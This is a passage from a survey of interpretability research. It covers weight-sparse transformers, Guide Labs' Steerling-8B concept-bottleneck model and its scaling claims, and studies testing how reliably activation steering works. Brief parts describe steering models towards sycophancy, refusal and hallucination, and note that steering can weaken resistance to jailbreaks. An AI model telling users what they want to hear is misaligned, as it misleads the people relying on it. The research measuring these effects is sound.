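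The abstract gives 12 to 31% as the share of weights in sparse models that are interpretable, which matches neither column. The abstract of the ICML version, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives 17 to 35%, the range before the stricter test. The percentages vary by up to about 30 points depending on which language model writes the rules, but the order of the four models stays the same.

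Even in the best case, about 85% of the nonzero weights fail the stricter test. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim say that most of the sparse models' parameters have an explanation if zeros count as trivially interpretable, but that is true of any model with enough zeros, so it is not a useful measure of understanding. Weights with larger effects are more likely to pass, which is a fairer argument for the sparse models. Many of the failures involve effects too small to measure reliably.

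This method avoids the pruning problem because it removes one weight and leaves everything else running, so no other deletion can cancel the error. It also uses general text rather than a single task. But weights that back each other up, as Llama's six "an" neurons do, can look unimportant when removed one at a time.

Anthropic's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2026) helps explain why dense weights are harder to describe. It rewrites a one-layer dense model as direct connections between tokens, learned features and outputs. The strongest direct connection from the token "IN" promoted "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Such connections seem to be side effects of squeezing many connections through a small residual stream. Helpful and harmful connections occurred at every strength, so strength alone didn't show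 whether a connection was useful. This supports judging weights by their effect on predictions, as Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim do.

Their method also shows individual neurons in more detail. One neuron in Drori's sparse model seems to detect speech verbs such as "said" and "whispered". Of the 20 input weights the researchers examined, six raise its activation on such verbs, three lower it on verbs like "thought" and "believed", and seven respond to punctuation. Some of these weights don't pass the test individually, and another 66 had effects too small to analyse. The label "speech verbs" describes the neuron's output fairly well but leaves out several separate influences on it.

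The rules describe when a weight matters, not what it computes. Most of them check one token, and none uses text more than eight tokens back. For example, one weight in the circuit that closes quotation marks prevents the model from closing a string too early. The best rule for that weight scored −0.98 with only the current token available and 0.83 when it could also check up to eight earlier tokens. Weights that respond to meaning or to more distant text could therefore have clear roles and still fail the test.

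The new text came from the same kind of source as the text used to write the rules, so the study doesn't show whether the descriptions hold for other kinds of text. Both sparse models are also small. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim want to repeat the test on larger sparse models that perform multi-step tasks, to find out whether sparse training generally produces readable weights or did so only in these models.

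## Routing predictions through named concepts in an 8-billion-parameter model, 2025 and 2026

Researchers train the sparse models described so far before working out what their units mean. The company Guide Labs instead drew up a list of about 33,000 concepts before training Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model it released in February 2026. It labelled the training text with them and trained the model to express its predictions in terms of those concepts and others it learned on its own.

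### Concept bottlenecks and leakage

The design derives from concept bottleneck models, which Koh and colleagues introduced for classification in 2020. These models work in two stages. In one that identifies birds in photographs, the first stage might score concepts such as "red wings" and "hooked beak", and the second would choose the species from those scores alone. A person can read the scores, correct a wrong one, and see whether the answer changes.

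The weak point is concept leakage, in which a concept's score carries information beyond the concept it names. Suppose the score for "sports" is 0.90 in sports articles about women and 0.95 in those about men. Both scores correctly indicate sports, but the second stage could use the difference to choose between "she" and "he". Training the two stages together encourages leakage, because extra information in the scores helps the final answer. To prevent this, Koh and colleagues trained the second stage on the correct concept labels instead of the first stage's scores.

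A concept bottleneck is harder to build for predicting text than for identifying birds, because no list of topics determines the next word. Steerling-8B therefore has two more channels for information that its labelled concepts miss.

### How Steerling-8B splits up a prediction

Most of Steerling-8B is an ordinary dense transformer with 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 channels. It is a diffusion model, which means that it fills in masked tokens within blocks of 64 instead of always predicting the next one. The concept module comes after the last layer. In the technical report on the model, Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), it rewrites the stream's final value h as

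h̄ = k̂ + û + ε

Here k̂ is the sum of the labelled concepts, û the sum of the discovered concepts, and ε the remainder. Each concept has its own learned vector, which the module multiplies by an activation between 0 and 1. For each token, the finished model uses only the 32 strongest of 33,732 labelled concepts and the 128 strongest of 101,196 discovered ones. The discovered concepts start without names. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) identifies some of them, including British spelling, "you" in six languages and broken Unicode characters.

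The training text had over a trillion tokens, too many for people to label by hand, so Guide Labs used AI models. Mistral Small, an open model with 24 billion parameters, tagged 44 million short passages. Guide Labs grouped the 14 million distinct tags into concepts, which Mistral Small then named. A smaller model trained on these examples then labelled all 11 billion passages in the training text. In a blind test on 34 concepts, eight people rated how well different names fitted the words typical of each concept. The average rating was 3.98 out of 5 for Mistral Small's names and 3.50 for names written by other people.

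So the names are sensible, at least for the concepts in the test. The labels are less certain to be on the right passages. Mistral also rated the smaller model's labels on new passages, giving them an average of 2.94 on a scale where 2 means "weakly present" and 3 means "moderately present".

Because the output layer is linear, the amount each part adds to a token's score is its dot product with the token's output weights. In a made-up model with two channels, if the final value is (3, 2) and the output weights for "goal" are (1, 0.5), the score for "goal" is 3 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 4.

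| Part | Vector | Added to the score of "goal" |
|---|---|---|
| "Football" (labelled), activation 0.8 | 0.8 × (2, 1) = (1.6, 0.8) | 2.00 |
| "Informal tone" (labelled), activation 0.5 | 0.5 × (0, 1) = (0, 0.5) | 0.25 |
| A discovered concept, activation 0.5 | 0.5 × (2, 0) = (1, 0) | 1.00 |
| Remainder | (0.4, 0.7) | 0.75 |
| Total | (3, 2) | 4.00 |

The account is exact only because the remainder is whatever the concepts leave over. If the module had not detected football at all, the remainder's contribution would rise from 0.75 to 2.75 and "goal" would still score 4. Guide Labs notes in an appendix that the rewritten value h̄ always equals h. In normal use, then, the module itemises a prediction that the dense layers have already computed, without restricting what the model can predict.

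*Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) gives an earlier description of the design, in which every prediction goes through concepts because the model passes on only k̂ + û, with no remainder. When Guide Labs trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model that way, its score on HellaSwag levelled off at about 31%, compared with 36% for a model with a remainder and 25% for guessing, so the company kept the remainder. Guide Labs' release post, *Steerling-8B* (2026), reports that removing the remainder from the finished 8B model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. This is better evidence that the concepts carry most of what the model needs than the exact sum is, although it counts the discovered concepts as well as the labelled ones.

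The module still has superposition, because its 33,732 concept vectors have to overlap in 4,096 dimensions. Guide Labs writes that the module sidesteps superposition because each concept has its own vector. The difference from ordinary superposition is that researchers know the vectors and their intended meanings in advance.

### Four training losses

Pretraining lowers the sum of four losses. The first is the ordinary one for predicting masked tokens, computed from h̄.

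The second, the concept loss, rewards the module for detecting the labelled concepts. The labels mark which concepts appear in a passage but not at which tokens, so the module combines its estimates for the individual tokens into the probability that a concept appears at least once. For a three-token passage with estimates of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, this probability is 1 − (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2), or about 0.84.

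The reconstruction loss trains the discovered concepts to reproduce the part of h that the correct labels do not explain, which keeps the remainder small. The discovered concepts could still repeat the labelled ones, so the independence loss penalises correlation between the two, but only linear correlation.

None of these losses prevents leakage. The first encourages it by rewarding the model for using labelled concepts' activations to pass on anything that helps to predict tokens. To counter leakage, Guide Labs adapts Koh and colleagues' remedy. During training, it replaces the model's own activations for labelled concepts with the correct labels, always at first and later half of the time. Correct labels are unavailable when the model is in use, so it must also learn to work without them. The share of activations replaced therefore falls to zero over the last 150 billion of the 1.35 trillion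 training tokens, which removes the protection against leakage in the final stage.

By Guide Labs' own definitions, a concept can leak, or encode information its name doesn't cover, even when the module computes the concept's contribution to a score exactly. If "sports" also encodes gender, the name describes only part of what "sports" added to the score. A direct test would check whether the activation of "sports" predicts gender among passages that are all labeled "sports". None of the company's four main measures of interpretability does this.

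A forum post about the release, also titled *Steerling-8B*, objects that training a model to match concept labels could make it look interpretable without the concepts having a causal effect on its decisions. This seems too pessimistic about the last step, where changing a concept's contribution does change the scores if the remainder stays fixed. But the dense layers may compute a decision in a way that has little to do with the labels, and the module would then represent the result using the labelled concepts.

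### Steering with the model's own directions

To make Steerling-8B write about a concept, Guide Labs scales the concept's vector to length 1 and adds it to the residual stream at every masked position, from a chosen layer onwards. This is ordinary steering, except that the direction is one of the model's parameters, so researchers don't have to estimate it from examples.

The same strength would affect some concepts much more than others, so the method sets it separately for each:

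γ = τ / (largest dot product of the direction with any token's output weights)

The target τ is the same for all concepts. Suppose τ is 7 and the direction for "football" has dot products of 1.4 with "goal", 0.6 with "match" and −0.6 with "verdict". Then γ is 7 / 1.4 = 5, and adding γ times the direction once at the output changes the three scores by 7, 3 and −3. The actual effect can differ because the method adds the direction at several layers, and later layers respond to the change.

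Suppression needs more care, because subtracting a direction raises every token that points the other way.

| Token | Change from adding the direction | From subtracting it | From one-sided subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| "goal" | +7 | −7 | −7 |
| "match" | +3 | −3 | −3 |
| "verdict" | −3 | +3 | 0 |

In the real model, subtracting a concept for academic and commercial publishing promoted unrelated tokens such as "problem" and "breakpoints". The one-sided version applies ReLU to the dot products before subtracting, so it lowers the logits of tokens that the concept favours and leaves the others unchanged. The full method also pushes the residual stream away from the concept.

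After training on the first 1.2 trillion tokens, the model did not respond reliably to steering. Roughly a third of less common concepts never became active at any steering strength. Guide Labs attributed this to the model never having been trained with a concept's direction added. So in the final stage of training, it inserted four short phases in which it added a concept's direction and rewarded the model both for activating that concept and for favouring its typical words.

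### How well does steering work?

*Steering Interpretable Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) tested 100 concepts on 20 prompts each, for 2,000 samples in total. A second evaluation, in the technical report, used 72 random concepts and 128-token continuations of a fixed prompt. In both, a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model scored how strongly the text expressed the concept and how well it read. In the second evaluation, both scores run from 0 to 2. The last column is the harmonic mean of the two averages, which is low if either is low.

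| Evaluation | Method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February, 100 concepts | No steering | 0.015 | 1.633 | 0.029 |
| | Steering | 0.783 | 1.371 | 0.997 |
| June, 72 concepts, before the final training stage | No steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| | Concept described in the prompt | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| | Steering | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| June, after the final stage | Steering | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

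With steering, the requested concept goes from almost absent to usually detectable. The February evaluation compared steered text only with unsteered text. The June evaluation also compared steering with describing the concept in the prompt, a comparison missing from the 2023 codebook experiment. Steering expressed the concept more strongly than prompting did, but the text was much worse, and prompting did better overall.

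The final training stage raised the steering score to 1.148, nearly closing the gap with prompting's 1.156. But the prompting score comes from the earlier version of the model, and the report gives none for the finished version, where prompting might also have improved. Neither version was trained to follow instructions, which put prompting at a disadvantage. A fairer test for practical use would compare steering with a plain request to an instruction-tuned model.

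Averaging the scores before taking their harmonic mean also hides failures. If half of the texts scored 2 for the concept and 0 for quality, and the other half the reverse, both averages would be 1 and so would their harmonic mean, although every text had failed on one of the two scores. Guide Labs also calculated the harmonic mean for each text and then averaged the results, which gives the finished model a score of 0.963.

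The new steering phases account for only part of the improvement. In a shorter 10-billion-token experiment, the same training scored 1.088 without them and 1.189 with them. Most of the difference was in quality, which rose from 0.989 to 1.139.

There is much less evidence that the model can suppress a concept than that it can add one. Nguyen gives an example of trying to stop the model from mentioning landlord–tenant law when a tenant asks about an unreturned deposit. But the evaluation scores measure only how well the model adds a concept, not how often a suppressed concept still comes through or how often a plain instruction to avoid the subject would have worked.

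### The scaling study

Guide Labs trained autoregressive models, which predict the next token, and diffusion models, each with and without the module, to test whether it limits the performance of larger models. The transformers had between about 10 million and 5 billion parameters. For each of several compute budgets, the researchers trained models of different sizes and estimated the lowest loss achievable with that budget.

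They describe the result as a small, fixed penalty, with loss falling along parallel lines for models with and without the module. Their fitted curves are not quite parallel. The best loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.060 for autoregressive models without the module and −0.070 with it. For diffusion models, the exponents are −0.053 without it and −0.072 with it. The 90% intervals don't overlap in either pair. If these fits are accurate, the module's penalty shrinks as compute grows.

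Guide Labs cautions that the smallest models distort this comparison. Every model gets the same 33,732 labelled concepts. When the module is added to a 10-million-parameter transformer, it makes up about 89% of all parameters, compared with about 4% in Steerling-8B. This makes small models with the module unusually inefficient, so the improvement with size looks steeper than it otherwise would. The runs are good evidence that the penalty doesn't grow with scale over the range they cover, but they can't establish that it is constant.

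That range is narrower than the company's "three orders of magnitude of compute". The runs with the module used between 10¹⁹ and 3 × 10²⁰ operations, a factor of about 31. Steerling-8B used 7.6 × 10²², roughly 250 times as much as the largest of those runs. The study includes no 8B model without the module, so nobody has measured the module's effect on performance at that size.

Guide Labs compared Steerling-8B's loss with extrapolations from the small training runs. The actual loss was 2.72. A curve that allows for a minimum possible loss gave 2.61, while a simple power law gave 2.25, which is much too low. The company published both estimates after training the model, so they are a weaker test than a forecast made in advance.

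The study also tracks four measures of interpretability on held-out text. Two are the training losses described above, concept loss and independence loss. The third, concept contribution, is the share of a token's score that comes from labelled and discovered concepts rather than the remainder. For the fourth, alignment, Mistral rates from 1 to 5 how well a concept's name and description match the tokens its vector promotes most.

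| Measure | Better when | Extrapolated to 8B | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | lower | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss | lower | 2.19 | 1.55 |
| Concept contribution | higher | 0.919 | 0.876 |
| Alignment | higher | 3.87 | 3.77 |

All four measures improved with compute in both families. For the 8B model, three were close to their extrapolated values, and the fourth, independence loss, was better than expected.

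Compute on its own is a rough guide, because one can spend it on a bigger model or on more text. Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026), published in August, separates the two. For P parameters and D training tokens, it fits each measure m as

m = e ± (A / P^α + B / D^β)

where e is the value the measure approaches with unlimited scale. The fits based on compute alone explained between 49% and 75% of the variation between models (R² of 0.49 to 0.75). Separating parameters from data raised this to between 62% and 94%. Some increase was inevitable, since the new formula has five adjustable numbers instead of three, but the pattern is informative. Detecting concepts and keeping the two kinds apart depended mostly on the number of parameters, whereas alignment depended mostly on the amount of data.

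### Do larger models become easier to understand?

Guide Labs concludes that, by its measures, a model becomes easier to understand as it grows. Several features of those measures make this claim much narrower than it sounds.

Two of the four measures are losses that training directly lowers, and training losses usually fall when a model gets more compute. The results are still useful because they show that the goals don't conflict at larger sizes and that the improvement holds on new text. But they suggest that bigger models are better at labelling passages, more than that their workings are simpler.

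Even the improvement in labelling depends on the measure. In December 2025, Ismail and colleagues reported that concept detection stayed flat across three model sizes. They used the AUC, the chance that a passage with a concept scores higher than one without it. Steerling-8B's AUC is 96.2%, so if one passage in a thousand contains the concept, about 38 of the others will on average score higher.

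Concept contribution counts the discovered concepts as well as the labelled ones. In the "goal" example, it would be 81%, while the labelled concepts account for only 56%. It also sums absolute values, so contributions that cancel still count. If the labelled concepts add 10 to a score, the discovered ones subtract 9 and the remainder adds 1, the measure is 95%, although the remainder accounts for half of the final score of 2.

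The library stays the same size while the models grow. The narrowest stream in the study, with 320 channels, has far less room for 33,732 vectors than one with 4,096, so the task gets easier as the models widen. The weight-sparse results have a similar limitation, since their test tasks also stayed the same as the models became wider. Larger models probably also learn more that isn't in the library, and a harder test would expand the library along with the model.

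The 32 dense layers beneath the module work like those of any other transformer. In one of the report's examples, a user asks whether to put all their savings into one stock. The concepts that contribute most to part of the answer include "Risk and Danger", "Investing and Capital Markets" and "Second-Person Address". They describe what the answer is about, but not why the model recommended diversifying or how it would have handled a harder question. Guide Labs says it doesn't claim to explain every neuron or attention head. The four measures don't assess those parts of the model, which do most of the computing.

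Training indirectly connects a concept's vector with the words that express it, although the company rightly notes that alignment improved without a pretraining loss that connects them directly. When the correct label "football" replaces the model's own activation, the vector for "football" helps to predict the words in that passage, so training adjusts it to promote words about football. In 1.5-billion-parameter test models, alignment reached about 3.7 when correct labels replaced half of the activations, and stalled near 2.6 when that share fell to zero.

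The final training stage added a loss that directly rewards typical words. This explains little of the result, because alignment was already 3.73 beforehand and only rose to 3.77. The result looks weaker next to the test model, which had reached nearly the same score at less than a fifth of the size and with a small fraction of the data. Mistral is also not a fully independent judge of whether the words match the names, because it wrote the names.

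The measures also did not improve steadily as Steerling-8B trained on more text. Alignment peaked near 4 in the first third of pretraining and then fell. Concept loss dropped early and then rose slowly, while independence loss rose sharply in the final third, to around 2.7. Guide Labs blames a schedule that masked too many tokens late in the run, combined with less help from correct labels. The final stage reduced independence loss to 1.55. Guide Labs' explanation may well be right, but it would mean that the training schedule can outweigh the effect of scale.

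An 8-billion-parameter model can learn tens of thousands of named directions, most of which promote roughly the right words, and this doesn't seem to get harder as models grow. That is still useful, but it doesn't show whether the rest of the model becomes any easier to understand.

### Capability, and who has checked the results

Steerling-8B averages 51.6% on seven benchmarks, about 10% below the average of six open models that used roughly 2 to 16 times as much compute.

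| Model | Compute relative to Steerling-8B | Average | GSM8K (school mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1 | 51.6% | 44.4% |
| Llama 2 7B | about 2 | 48.2% | 13.1% |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 2 | 49.3% | 17.4% |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2 | 61.8% | 70.3% |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4 | 67.3% | 67.5% |
| Gemma 7B | about 5 | 60.4% | 46.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | about 16 | 60.0% | 48.7% |

Steerling-8B has a higher average score than Llama 2 and DeepSeek but not LLaDA, so Guide Labs' claim that it is ahead of models trained with comparable compute is only partly true. LLaDA is the closest match because it is also a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters. The lead over Llama 2 and DeepSeek comes entirely from GSM8K. Without that test, Steerling-8B would average 52.9%, Llama 2 54.0% and DeepSeek 54.6%. Steerling-8B's GSM8K score was only 14.0% before the final training stage, which included a large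 amount of mathematics. These figures show that the model is reasonably capable for its compute, but they don't isolate the concept module's effect on performance because the models' training data also differed.

Nearly all of the evidence comes from Guide Labs, which sells the model. Its commercial platform uses an instruction-tuned version of Steerling-8B and went on sale eight days before the technical report came out. *Introducing Clarity* advertises the platform as "the first inherently interpretable AI platform". The technical report discloses more than most reports about what went wrong in training, and much of the criticism above relies on its appendices, but the company chose the measures and ran the tests.

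At least one outside study has tested the model's steering. *Interpretability without actionability* (March 2026) set Steerling-8B's concept activations to chosen values as part of a study of medical errors. According to its full title, mechanistic methods "cannot correct language model errors despite near-perfect internal representations". The study may not have been an ideal test of this model. It describes the model's 33,732 concepts as medical, but only 8% of them fall under medicine, and the version available at the time had not been trained to follow instructions.

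No independent group seems to have checked the scaling results. Anyone can download Steerling-8B and look for leakage, but testing whether interpretability improves with size would require retraining the smaller models, with and without the module.

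## Does steering a concept work beyond the prompts it was shown on? Tests from 2024 to 2026

The steering demonstrations in TopK models and through bridges used a handful of prompts, and the comparison of steering with prompting in Steerling-8B used one. A direction that works on these prompts may fail on others, or damage the text in ways nobody measured. Researchers have tested steering far more thoroughly on dense models, and those results provide a standard for judging steering in sparse models.

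### What a fair test needs

In a fair test, researchers choose many concepts before they know which ones steer well. They measure the effect on prompts they didn't use to find the steering direction or set its strength. They compare the direction with a random one of the same length, because any large enough change to the model's activations changes the text. They also compare it with prompting and fine-tuning, which a developer would otherwise use.

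The test also has to measure damage in the same responses as the intended change. In AxBench, a benchmark from 2025, a language model rates each response from 0 to 2 for how clearly it contains the concept (c), how well it follows the user's instruction (i) and how fluent it is (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

or 0 if any rating is 0. A fluent, relevant response that only hints at the concept, with ratings of 1, 2 and 2, scores 1.5. A response that repeats the concept's name until the text falls apart, with ratings of 2, 0 and 0, scores 0. Because AxBench calculates this score for each response before averaging, it doesn't hide failures the way Guide Labs' main steering score can.

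Three ratings still do not measure most of the possible damage. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) covers 67 behaviours in three models and reports that side effects are widespread and often lopsided. Steering towards one behaviour can strengthen a second, while steering towards the second weakens the first.

### How often steering has the opposite effect

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tested steering in Llama-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-14B on 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions, ranging from personality traits to sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each question had two answers, one of which matched the behaviour being tested. To get a steering vector, they averaged the difference between the model's activations on the two answers over many questions. They added this vector at strengths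 from −1.5 to 1.5 while the model answered new questions, and recorded the matching answer's score minus the other answer's. They measured how well steering worked by the slope of a line fitted to these differences against the vector's strength.

Earlier studies had mostly reported averages, which hide failures. If the slope is 1 for one question and −0.5 for another, the average of 0.25 looks like a modest success, even though steering had the wrong effect on the second question. In several datasets, almost half of the questions had negative slopes. This was partly due to a superficial bias in some vectors, which worked much better when the matching answer was option A than when it was option B, or the reverse, even though the questions used to build each vector were evenly balanced between the two.

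*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) later reported that steering shifted the model's answers in the wrong direction on 29% to 43% of test questions, depending on the type of prompt used to build the vector. Steering worked more reliably when the individual activation differences used to build a vector pointed in similar directions, so researchers can spot some weak vectors before using them.

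Tan and colleagues tested steering under changed prompts by adding instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Behaviours that steered well without the instructions usually also steered well with them. The rank correlation was 0.891 in Llama and 0.694 in Qwen, where 1 would mean that the order of the behaviours stayed the same. But steering was weaker on average under the changed prompts, and it tended to carry over less well when the instructions changed the unsteered model's behaviour more. This is a problem because people mostly want steering for behaviour that a model doesn't already show.

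All of these results come from multiple-choice questions. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, also had models write freely, using the same kind of vector for seven behaviours in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. On new multiple-choice questions, steering moved the probability of the matching answer by an average of 12.4 percentage points in the intended direction. The effect was almost exactly the same on the questions Raj had used to choose the layer and strength. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

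The effect shrank on less similar questions. Raj built sycophancy vectors from questions about politics and tested them on questions about language-processing research, and vice versa. In the nine cases where steering clearly worked on the subject the vector was built from, a median of 46.5% of the effect carried over to the other subject.

In free text, a language model rated how strongly each response showed the behaviour, from 0 to 4.

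| Behaviour | Steered away from it | No steering | Steered towards it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination (making things up) | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Sycophancy was the only behaviour that steering both increased and decreased as intended. Steering away from hallucination increased it about as much as steering towards it did. With 24 prompts per behaviour, the smaller differences may be noise, but a vector that works on multiple-choice questions does not always work when the model writes its own answer.

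Raj had also limited the steering strengths so that accuracy on three standard benchmarks would fall by at most 3 percentage points. On new questions, 40 of the 55 settings that involved any steering still had the intended effect and stayed within that limit. School mathematics was not among the three benchmarks, and accuracy on it fell by 10 points on average. Only 14 of the 56 individual drops were clear, because each mathematics test had just 64 problems, but protecting some abilities evidently doesn't protect the rest.

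### AxBench: steering against prompting and fine-tuning

Wu, Arora and colleagues built AxBench to compare steering methods with each other and with ordinary alternatives. For each of two layers, they took 500 concepts from the published labels of SAE features for Gemma 2 and tested them on general instructions, such as requests for advice or a poem. The table gives the scores for the 9-billion-parameter model, as listed in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025).

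| Method | How it works | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | A language model writes an instruction to include the concept | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT | Trains a small edit to the activations | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| LoRA | Fine-tunes a small set of added weights | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | Trains a single direction | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Mean difference | Subtracts average activations without the concept from those with it | 0.322 | 0.158 |
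| SAE feature | Raises the feature with the matching label | 0.191 | 0.140 |

Prompting won easily, and SAE features did worse than a simple difference between averages. The SAE's result is especially poor given that the concepts came from its own labels. Prompting had an advantage because this version of Gemma was trained to follow instructions, but so are most models that people use.

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to 23 methods and a much wider range of damage, including lost knowledge, worse mathematics, social bias and weaker resistance to jailbreaks. A-PSR, a newer method that trains a direction and varies its strength from token to token, beat prompting on AxBench's overall score. But any method that changes activations and had a stronger effect than prompting also did more damage, averaged across 11 kinds of side effect.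 This held for both the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2.

They also tested methods built for English on instructions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The table gives the changes in two of the AxBench ratings for the smaller model.

| Method | Gain in concept, English | Gain in concept, other languages | Loss of relevance, English | Loss of relevance, other languages | Overall gain kept |
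|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 1.03 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 100% |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 1.12 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 92% |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 1.34 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 92% |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 66% |
| Mean difference | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 46% |

Steering with the mean difference expressed the concept just as strongly in the other languages as in English, but the loss of relevance more than doubled. A test that only counts mentions of a topic, like the one used for codebook features in 2023, would have shown steering carrying over perfectly. Yang, Jiang and colleagues left SAE features out of this comparison because they fell short of the required overall gain of 0.1 in English.

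### Choosing SAE features by their effect on the output

Arad and colleagues argued that AxBench had used the wrong features. People usually label an SAE feature by the text that activates it, but that text may have little to do with what the model writes when the feature is raised. One feature in an early layer of Gemma 2 activates on the word "primary". Raising it strongly made the model write "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". Another feature, in a later layer, promotes "hair" but isn't most active on that word. Raising it to a suitable strength made the model write a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

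To find features of the second kind, the researchers list the 20 tokens that a feature's direction promotes most. They raise the feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and look at whichever of these tokens the model now ranks highest. The output score is the increase in

(1 − r/V) × p

where p is the token's probability, r its rank and V the size of the vocabulary. A token near the top of the ranking with a probability of 0.8 gives a score of about 0.8.

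In Arad and colleagues' tests on AxBench, keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1 raised the score from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 (86%) and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31 (21%). They report a two- to threefold improvement from choosing better features because they compare the filtered results with the original AxBench scores of 0.191 and 0.140. Much of that improvement has another cause, since their rerun scored higher than the original even without the filter. They suggest that different instructions or an inconsistent judge may explain the difference.

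When the filter removes a feature, it also removes that feature's concept from the SAE's score, while the scores for prompting and fine-tuning still cover every concept. In a sample from all layers, even a threshold of 0.01 removed about 60% of features. The paper reports that the filtered SAE reaches 90.7% of the best comparable method's score at layer 20, but that figure compares it with LoRA, which scored 0.602, and both ReFT-r1 and LoReFT scored higher than LoRA. Prompting scored about twice as high as the filtered SAE. SAE features can therefore steer reasonably well for some concepts, but a particular concept may have no suitable feature.

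Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, improved the labels instead. They matched SAE features of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 to the tags that people give their posts on Stack Exchange forums, such as "baseball", and kept the 50 best matches per forum. On several forums, steering with these features scored about as well as AxBench's LoRA, though still below prompting. Adding the output score as a selection criterion made only a modest difference. This suggests that inaccurate labels caused much of the SAE's poor result, and that accurately labelled features often affect the output. But the selection again favours concepts that the SAE represents well, and the simpler labels also helped prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen also set the steering strength separately for each feature, whereas AxBench, by their account, used the same strength for all.

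Combining many features doesn't reliably improve steering. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that none of the selection methods it tested kept improving with more top-ranked features, because some of those features had little effect or the wrong effect.

### Detecting a concept and producing it

The "primary" example shows why a unit that detects a concept may not produce it. A unit's input weights determine when it fires, but its effect depends on how later layers use what it adds to the residual stream. Units in early layers often add information about the words already in the text, which later layers use to predict what comes next. In Gemma 2, Arad and colleagues found that features in the first half of the layers mostly detected concepts, while those in the last third mostly produced them. Few features did both well.

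Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, measured this gap across all 65,536 features of one SAE, using a model that answers questions about images rather than a language model alone. The SAE takes as input the activations of CLIP, the vision model that processes images for the question-answering model, LLaVA. An automatic method gave each feature a name from a list of 1,197 visual concepts and scored how well the name fitted the images that activated the feature. The researchers then gave LLaVA a blank white image, set one feature to a fixed value and asked for a one-word description. They scored how close the answer was in meaning to the feature's name.

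| | Steers worse than average | Steers better than average |
|---|---|---|
| Name fits worse than average | 36.26% | 25.03% |
| Name fits better than average | 19.87% | 18.84% |

Kulkarni and colleagues emphasise that only 19% of features are both interpretable and steerable. That figure depends heavily on their thresholds, and two unrelated scores split at their medians would give 25%. It is more useful to compare the features with well-fitting names, 49% of which steered better than average, with the others, 41% of which did. In this SAE, a clear meaning hardly helps to predict whether a feature is steerable. The proportions could differ in a language model, or with a harder task than describing a blank image in one word.

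Their remedy was to remove the features with the worst combined scores and train new units for concepts that a user chooses, which raised the average steering score by 14.5%. The new units resemble Steerling-8B's concept module, and their training included a loss that rewards steering, as did Steerling-8B's final training stage. Labeling a unit with a concept may not be enough to make that unit control the output.

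In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla decomposed steering vectors for 950 concepts in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 into SAE features. The feature for the intended concept was among the 20 strongest in at most 0.4% of cases. The vectors may steer the model in some other way, or the SAE may lack the right features or have wrong labels for them. Google DeepMind's team faced the same ambiguity with harmful requests.

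### When more of a direction does not mean more of the concept

In tests of 50 behaviours, *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (2025) found that increasing α in the steering formula, x′ = x + αv, usually makes a trait stronger at first and then weaker, although a larger α is often assumed to give more of the concept. This could be because a large α breaks the model, but *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) reports a stranger result.

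Hewitt trained a single vector that steers common language models towards four different tasks, each at its own strength and without steering for the other three. One of the tasks is to write responses with a negative tone. In a second experiment, Hewitt trained two vectors that each steer well for their own task, but adding them together steers the model towards an unrelated third task.

A network needs only a few neurons to behave like this. In a made-up example, later layers use the amount α of a direction to compute two scores:

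score for task A = ReLU(α) − 2 · ReLU(α − 1)

score for task B = ReLU(α − 1)

| α | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |

Doubling the strength replaces task A with task B. Adding two directions together can fail in the same way. If a and b are the amounts of the two directions, a neuron that computes ReLU(a + b − 1) outputs 0 when one amount is 1 and the other is 0, but outputs 1 when both are 1.

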